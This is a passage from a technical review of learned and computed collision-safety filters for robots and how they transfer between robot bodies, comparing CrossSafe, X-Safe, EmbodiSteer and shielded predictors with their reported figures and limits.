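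This is still useful for transfer, because a developer may be able to adapt the planner to a new robot by changing a few sentences instead of retraining it. In the terms used earlier, the requirement keeps its form but its numbers change. Those numbers have to be right. If a developer copies "I can lift 10 kg" into the prompt for an arm that can lift only 3 kg, a model that follows the prompt exactly will approve lifting a 7 kg pot of soup. Better instruction following would not prevent this mistake, which resembles the reuse of Ariane 4's software with assumptions that no longer held. The developer also has to anticipate every limit that matters, including less obvious ones such as a gripper pad that softens when it touches something hot.

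Knowledge of danger also depends partly on the body. ASIMOV-2.0 takes its injury scenes from hospital reports, and so far very few people have gone to hospital because a humanoid fell on them or trapped their fingers in its elbow. A model could therefore do well on burns, poisonings and falls but still overlook a danger that the robot itself creates.

Correct answers also don't guarantee safe behaviour. *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark for foundation models that control robots, and reports harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92% across six models. These rates apply to the benchmark's scenarios, not everyday use. A single harm rate also doesn't show whether a model overlooked the danger, misjudged the robot's limits or gave a sound order that the robot carried out badly.

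An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the rooms and jobs the same and changing only the robot. Each robot would do the jobs once with its correct limits in the prompt, once with no limits, and once with another robot's limits. The researchers would record contact forces, drops and near misses as well as success. If Kim and colleagues are right, mistakes about hot cups and allergies should stay about equally rare on every robot, while mistakes about weight, reach and stopping distance should increase when the limits are missing or wrong.

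## Can one learned safety filter protect several robot bodies?

A network that specifies only where the gripper should go may have no information about the robot's elbow, so a safety filter has to keep the elbow from hitting anything. Developers would save a lot of work if one filter could do this for every robot the network runs on.

### One hand movement, different elbows

Suppose an arm has two links of equal length, and its hand is 0.6 m in front of its shoulder at the same height. If each link is 0.4 m long, the elbow sits 26 cm above the line from shoulder to hand. If each is 0.5 m long, the elbow sits 40 cm above it. Only the first arm fits under a shelf 33 cm above that line, although both hands are in the same place.

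Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSteer*, measured how much such differences matter. They trained a network on demonstrations by a simulated gripper with no arm attached, then ran it on nine simulated arms with the same gripper and camera. The skill transferred fairly well, and without obstacles the network completed 90% of its tasks on average. Safe clearance did not transfer well. When the researchers placed obstacles around a tap that the robot had to turn on, the iiwa7 arm collided in 28% of attempts and the Franka Panda arm in 94%.

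A developer can either train a single filter on several robots, with a description of the robot's body as an input, or compute safe movements separately from each robot's geometric model. In the second approach, the robots share only the procedure.

### How CrossSafe works

CrossSafe, which Tabbara and colleagues published in September 2026, is a shared filter. They start from the hypothesis that detecting an obstacle and recognising the need to avoid it are much the same on any robot, while the movement that avoids it depends on the body. Their filter represents a robot as a list of tokens (sets of numbers), one for each moving link:

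1. A pretrained network, HoloBrain-0, turns camera and depth images into a description of the scene, and the position and orientation of each link into a token.
2. CrossSafe adds the link's velocity, its place in the arm and its position as a fraction of the arm's reach. Similar postures on long and short arms then produce similar numbers.
3. Each token takes in information from the scene, weighted partly by the distance and direction from the link to each part of it.
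4. A "critic" network scores the movement that the ordinary controller proposes, link by link. It combines the scores with a smooth version of the minimum, so the link in most danger counts most.
5. If the result is zero or more, the robot makes the proposed movement. If it is negative, a second network, the safe policy, supplies a change for each joint within that robot's speed limits.

The filter applies the same weights to every link, so it can accept an arm with more joints than any it trained on. The critic approximates the value function *V* described earlier, and the set of states it rejects approximates each robot's backward reachable tube.

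The approximation has a built-in bias. During training, the critic's target for a state with clearance *h* is

*y* = (1 − *γ*)*h* + *γ* min{*h*, max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*)},

where *Q*(*s*′, *a*) is the critic's score for taking action *a* in the next state, and *γ* is 0.9. The exact value function would need *γ* = 1. With 0.9, a collision *k* steps ahead has a weight of only 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 7% for a collision one second ahead at 25 steps per second. The discounted value is never lower than the true one, so even a perfectly trained critic could accept a state from which a collision is unavoidable. This probably makes little difference for an arm that can stop in a fraction of a second.

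### Holding out each robot in turn

Tabbara and colleagues tested CrossSafe in simulation on five two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket. They put a drinks carton on the path between the object and its destination and used a planner that ignored the carton, so collisions were frequent without a filter. They trained five filters, each on four of the robots, and tested each filter on all five robots. For comparison, they also trained five filters on one robot each.

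Collisions fell from 64.1% of episodes to 39.8% on robots the filter had trained on, and to 49.8% on held-out robots. With the single-robot filters, the collision rate was 37.6% on the robot each filter had trained on and 54.4% on the others. The table breaks down the held-out results, using averages calculated from the paper's figures for each task.

| Held-out robot | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter from four other robots | Collisions, filters from one other robot | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter from four other robots |
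|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 40.0% | 59.5% | 32.8% | 30.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 44.4% | 34.8% | 24.0% | 4.0% |
| Franka Panda | 66.0% | 60.4% | 67.8% | 40.4% | 45.2% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 48.4% | 63.9% | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 56.0% | 45.8% | 26.8% | 29.2% |

On Piper, collisions rose from 129 to 140 in 250 episodes with the four-robot filter. A difference of that size could easily be chance if the episodes were independent, but the filter clearly gave Piper little or no protection. The drop on the Franka, from 165 collisions to 151, could also be chance. Tabbara and colleagues consider the Franka the clearest test of generalisation because it has seven joints per arm and the other four robots have six. Three simplified versions of CrossSafe, without the added link features, the distance weighting or both, all did worse on the Franka than no filter. Averaged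 across the held-out robots, though, their collision rates were 49.7% to 53.4%, close to the full version's 49.8%.

Training on four robots instead of one helped on three of the held-out robots and hurt on two. The four-robot filters did better by 4.6 percentage points on average, which is less than the standard deviation of about 8 points among the five filters of each kind. They also began with four times as many recorded trajectories, so some of the advantage may come from more data rather than more varied bodies.

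### Lost work and a familiar encoder

A filter can reduce collisions by stopping the robot from completing its task. This seems to have happened on Aloha-AgileX, where a filter trained on that robot cut collisions from 66.4% to 13.3%, the largest reduction in the study, but task success fell from 24% to 2%. Without Aloha-AgileX, collisions on training robots fell by less on average, from 63.5% to about 46%. Across all five robots, task success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% on training robots and to 29.4% on held-out ones.

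An episode can count as both a success and a collision. The unfiltered ARX-X5, for example, stacked the blocks in 72% of episodes and hit the carton in 82%. The paper does not report how often a robot finished a task without hitting anything, which is what a user would most want to know. Contact force averaged 180 newtons per episode without a filter and 114 newtons on training robots with a filter. The average fell because fewer episodes had collisions. In episodes with a collision, it was about 280 newtons with or without a filter.

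The filter was not trained on the held-out robots, but its pretrained encoder had been trained on most of them. *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists Piper, Franka, UR5 and ARX arms in the encoder's training data, including recordings from the simulator that CrossSafe uses. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this data may have included the held-out robots. Results could be worse for a robot that is new to both the encoder and the filter. Training the encoder on a robot was not enough by itself, though, since Piper recordings made up about 46% of the encoder's training mix and Piper was the robot that gained nothing when held out.

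The files that describe each robot may also affect the results. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the encoder's successor, explains that these files can assign different axes to physically equivalent joints, and that these conventions affect what the network learns. The successor standardises the files. CrossSafe uses the older encoder, so some of the apparent differences between robot bodies may come from how their files were written.

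CrossSafe has no formal guarantee. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes this as a general drawback of approximating safety values with neural networks, which can handle complex systems but do not generalise easily. Tabbara and colleagues propose calibrating the critic to obtain a probabilistic guarantee, which would apply to conditions like those in the calibration data, so a new robot would probably need its own calibration. They have not yet tested the filter on hardware, where it would have to run faster because one pass takes 73 milliseconds on the processor they used and the controller acts every 40 milliseconds.

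### X-Safe computes a region for each arm

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, a paper first titled *Any-Body Guard*, use no learned safety function. They work in configuration space, where each point represents a complete set of joint angles. At every step, X-Safe does the following:

1. It takes a small box around the current joint angles, based on how far the joints may move in one step.
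2. It samples 1,024 points in the box and uses a simulator, with models of the arm and the objects around it, to check each point for a collision.
3. If too many points collide, it cuts away parts of the box with flat planes and samples again, up to 12 times.
4. It shortens the proposed movement where necessary to stay inside the remaining region, without changing the movement's direction in configuration space.

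If the region still fails the statistical test after 12 rounds, the arm moves towards the region's centre. Replacing this fallback with a plain stop reduced task success from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck beside obstacles.

The guarantee for a region that passes the test is

P(colliding share of the region > *ε*) ≤ *δ*,

with *ε* = 2% and *δ* = 0.5%. This limits how much of the region is dangerous, but the dangerous part could lie exactly where the robot is heading. To get from the region to the chance of a collision, Beaudin and colleagues assume that the robot picks its movement uniformly from the region, which a robot reaching for a particular can does not do. The bound also weakens with time. Over *n* steps it becomes *nδ*, which reaches 100% after 200 steps, and the simulated episodes averaged about 1,060.

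The theorem as printed also requires more samples than the paper used. The minimum is 2 ln(1/*δ*)/(*ετ*²), where *τ* is a setting of the statistical test. With the paper's *τ* of 0.5, this comes to about 2,120 samples, roughly twice the 1,024 used. For 1,024 samples, the same formula supports a *δ* of about 8%. Bounds of this kind tend to be loose, so the true confidence may be higher.

The measured results are much better than the guarantee. A simulated Franka picking up a can among clutter spent 31.3% of its time steps in collision without a filter and 0.04% with X-Safe, according to the paper's table (its text gives 0.02%). Task success fell from 73% to 66%. On a real xArm7, the unfiltered robot hit something in all 25 runs with an obstacle. With X-Safe, it hit nothing in 25 runs. By the calculation used earlier for clean records, the true collision rate could be as high as 11% per run.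 Its success rate fell from 52% to 44%, and successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54.

Moving X-Safe to another arm mainly requires that arm's model and maximum joint movement. So far the evidence covers two seven-joint arms and objects that stay still or move only occasionally. Beaudin and colleagues leave safety around moving people to future work.

### EmbodiSteer corrects a movement while the network generates it

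The network that Wang, Lv and colleagues trained is a diffusion policy, which starts from a random movement and refines it in 16 steps. EmbodiSteer keeps a version of the movement in the target arm's joint angles. At each step it works out where those angles put the hand, lets the network refine the hand's path, converts the result back to joint angles, and then changes the angles by Δ*q* to move the arm away from obstacles. The change has to satisfy

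∇*h* · Δ*q* ≥ *γ*(*d*<sub>safe</sub> − *h*),

where *h* is the smallest distance between the arm and an obstacle, *d*<sub>safe</sub> is a margin of 5 to 10 cm and *γ* here sets the strength of the correction. Among the changes that satisfy this, EmbodiSteer picks the one that disturbs the hand least, with a small penalty for moving the joints. An elbow can therefore swing aside while the hand carries on almost as before.

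Across nine simulated arms and three tasks, collisions fell from 57.6% to 11.5% and success rose from 35.7% to 64.2%. Correcting the movement only once, after the network had finished, gave 17.9% collisions and 57.0% success. Avoiding obstacles helped the simulated arms finish their tasks because the fixed obstacles often stopped the arms. On two real arms, collisions fell from 58 to 4 in 60 trials, and successes rose from 25 to 47.

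Wang, Lv and colleagues also tried putting obstacles in the training demonstrations, but this raised success on the tap task by only 2.4 points. Demonstrations made with a gripper that has no arm can show how to steer the hand around an obstacle, but not where to put an elbow.

EmbodiSteer does not guarantee safety either. It treats the distance to an obstacle as changing linearly with the joint angles and limits the size of each correction. One arm, the Rizon4, collided in 88% of attempts at the tap task both with and without EmbodiSteer. The method also requires the obstacles' locations. Adding errors of about 10 mm to the obstacles' positions and sizes, along with small errors in angle, raised the collision rate in a coffee-making task from 2.8% to 6.8%.

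### Shared predictions, separate limits

Zhong, Liu and Wang argue against sharing safety limits at all in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (August 2026). Their robots share a network that predicts whether a proposed movement will make progress or cause a collision. A door swings the same way whichever robot opens it, so they expect such predictions to carry over between robots. Each robot's own limits form a "shield", a set of eight fixed checks on every proposed movement. The network can rank the movements that pass but cannot approve one that the shield rejects.

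Their reason is that a network trained on pooled data would estimate a new robot's stopping distance by interpolating between other robots, and a wrong estimate could be dangerous. Under their design, adding a robot means writing its specification and verifying its stopping manoeuvre again, without retraining the network.

They tested the combination in 600 simulated episodes per configuration:

| Configuration | Task success | Collisions |
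|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 54% | 18% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Prediction only | 59% | 9% |
| Both | 62% | 3% |

Most of the reduction in collisions came from the shield. Adding the shield to the predictions raised success by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. With both parts, collisions still occurred in 3% of episodes, although every executed movement was supposed to pass the shield's checks. The shield only enforces limits on what its model contains, and Zhong and colleagues note that it could miss transparent obstacles or unexpected payloads, for example.

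These experiments used only one body. They ran on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks that are all performed by a fixed Franka Panda arm, according to *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026). Zhong and colleagues did not use a real robot and left their comparison across several bodies for later. Their case for separate limits therefore rests on reasoning, not on experiments, and their results also do not show whether the predictions transfer between bodies.

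### Learned or computed?

Both designs need each robot's description file, which CrossSafe uses to calculate link positions, velocities and joint limits. They differ in whether a network learns how to get from that description to a safe movement or software computes it.

The computed methods have better collision figures, but nobody has compared them with CrossSafe on the same tasks. X-Safe's simulation counts time steps in collision and CrossSafe counts episodes, so 0.04% and 49.8% can't be compared directly. X-Safe and EmbodiSteer also receive the shapes and positions of obstacles, while CrossSafe, once trained, works from camera and depth images. That could be an advantage in a messy room without a model of every object. For an arm in a mapped workcell, current evidence favours computing the limits from the arm's own model.

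### From arms to cars, ships and aircraft

The robots in these studies differ mainly in shape. They are all electric arms that stay in one place while they work, and they can stop quickly. Cars, ships and aircraft differ much more in how they accelerate, turn and stop.

X-Safe checks whether the next position is free of collisions, but not whether the machine could stop afterwards. This is reasonable for an arm moving in small steps. But a tanker heading for a quay 100 m away at 15 knots would also pass the check, because one second later it would still be 92 m away, even though it needs kilometres to stop. EmbodiSteer's constraint also uses distance without speed, which is not enough for a barrier proof even for a car. To protect a ship, either method would need its collision check replaced with a calculation of whether the ship can still avoid the quay.

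CrossSafe includes velocity and is meant to look ahead, so its general structure suits vehicles better, but its horizon would have to be much longer. With one step per second, *γ* would have to be about 0.9994 instead of 0.9 for a collision 20 minutes ahead to keep half its weight. A ship's hull would also be a single token, so the filter would lose the sharing between links that lets it handle an extra joint.

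A larger obstacle is that CrossSafe's tokens contain no mass or braking force. The filter could not distinguish between two arms with the same shape, posture and speed, even if one had much weaker brakes. *LBA-CBF* (2026) handles this kind of variation by inferring a robot's current dynamics from its recent movements, but it does so for a single robot whose dynamics change.

CrossSafe's uneven results on five fairly similar robots give little reason to expect that a filter trained on cars would protect a ship. The procedure of computing limits from each machine's own model seems more likely to transfer, with the limits recomputed for each machine, much as the developers of ACAS X recomputed its tables for drones. Learned filters might still be useful within a family of vehicles, such as harbour tugs of different sizes, if their inputs included mass, thrust and stopping performance.
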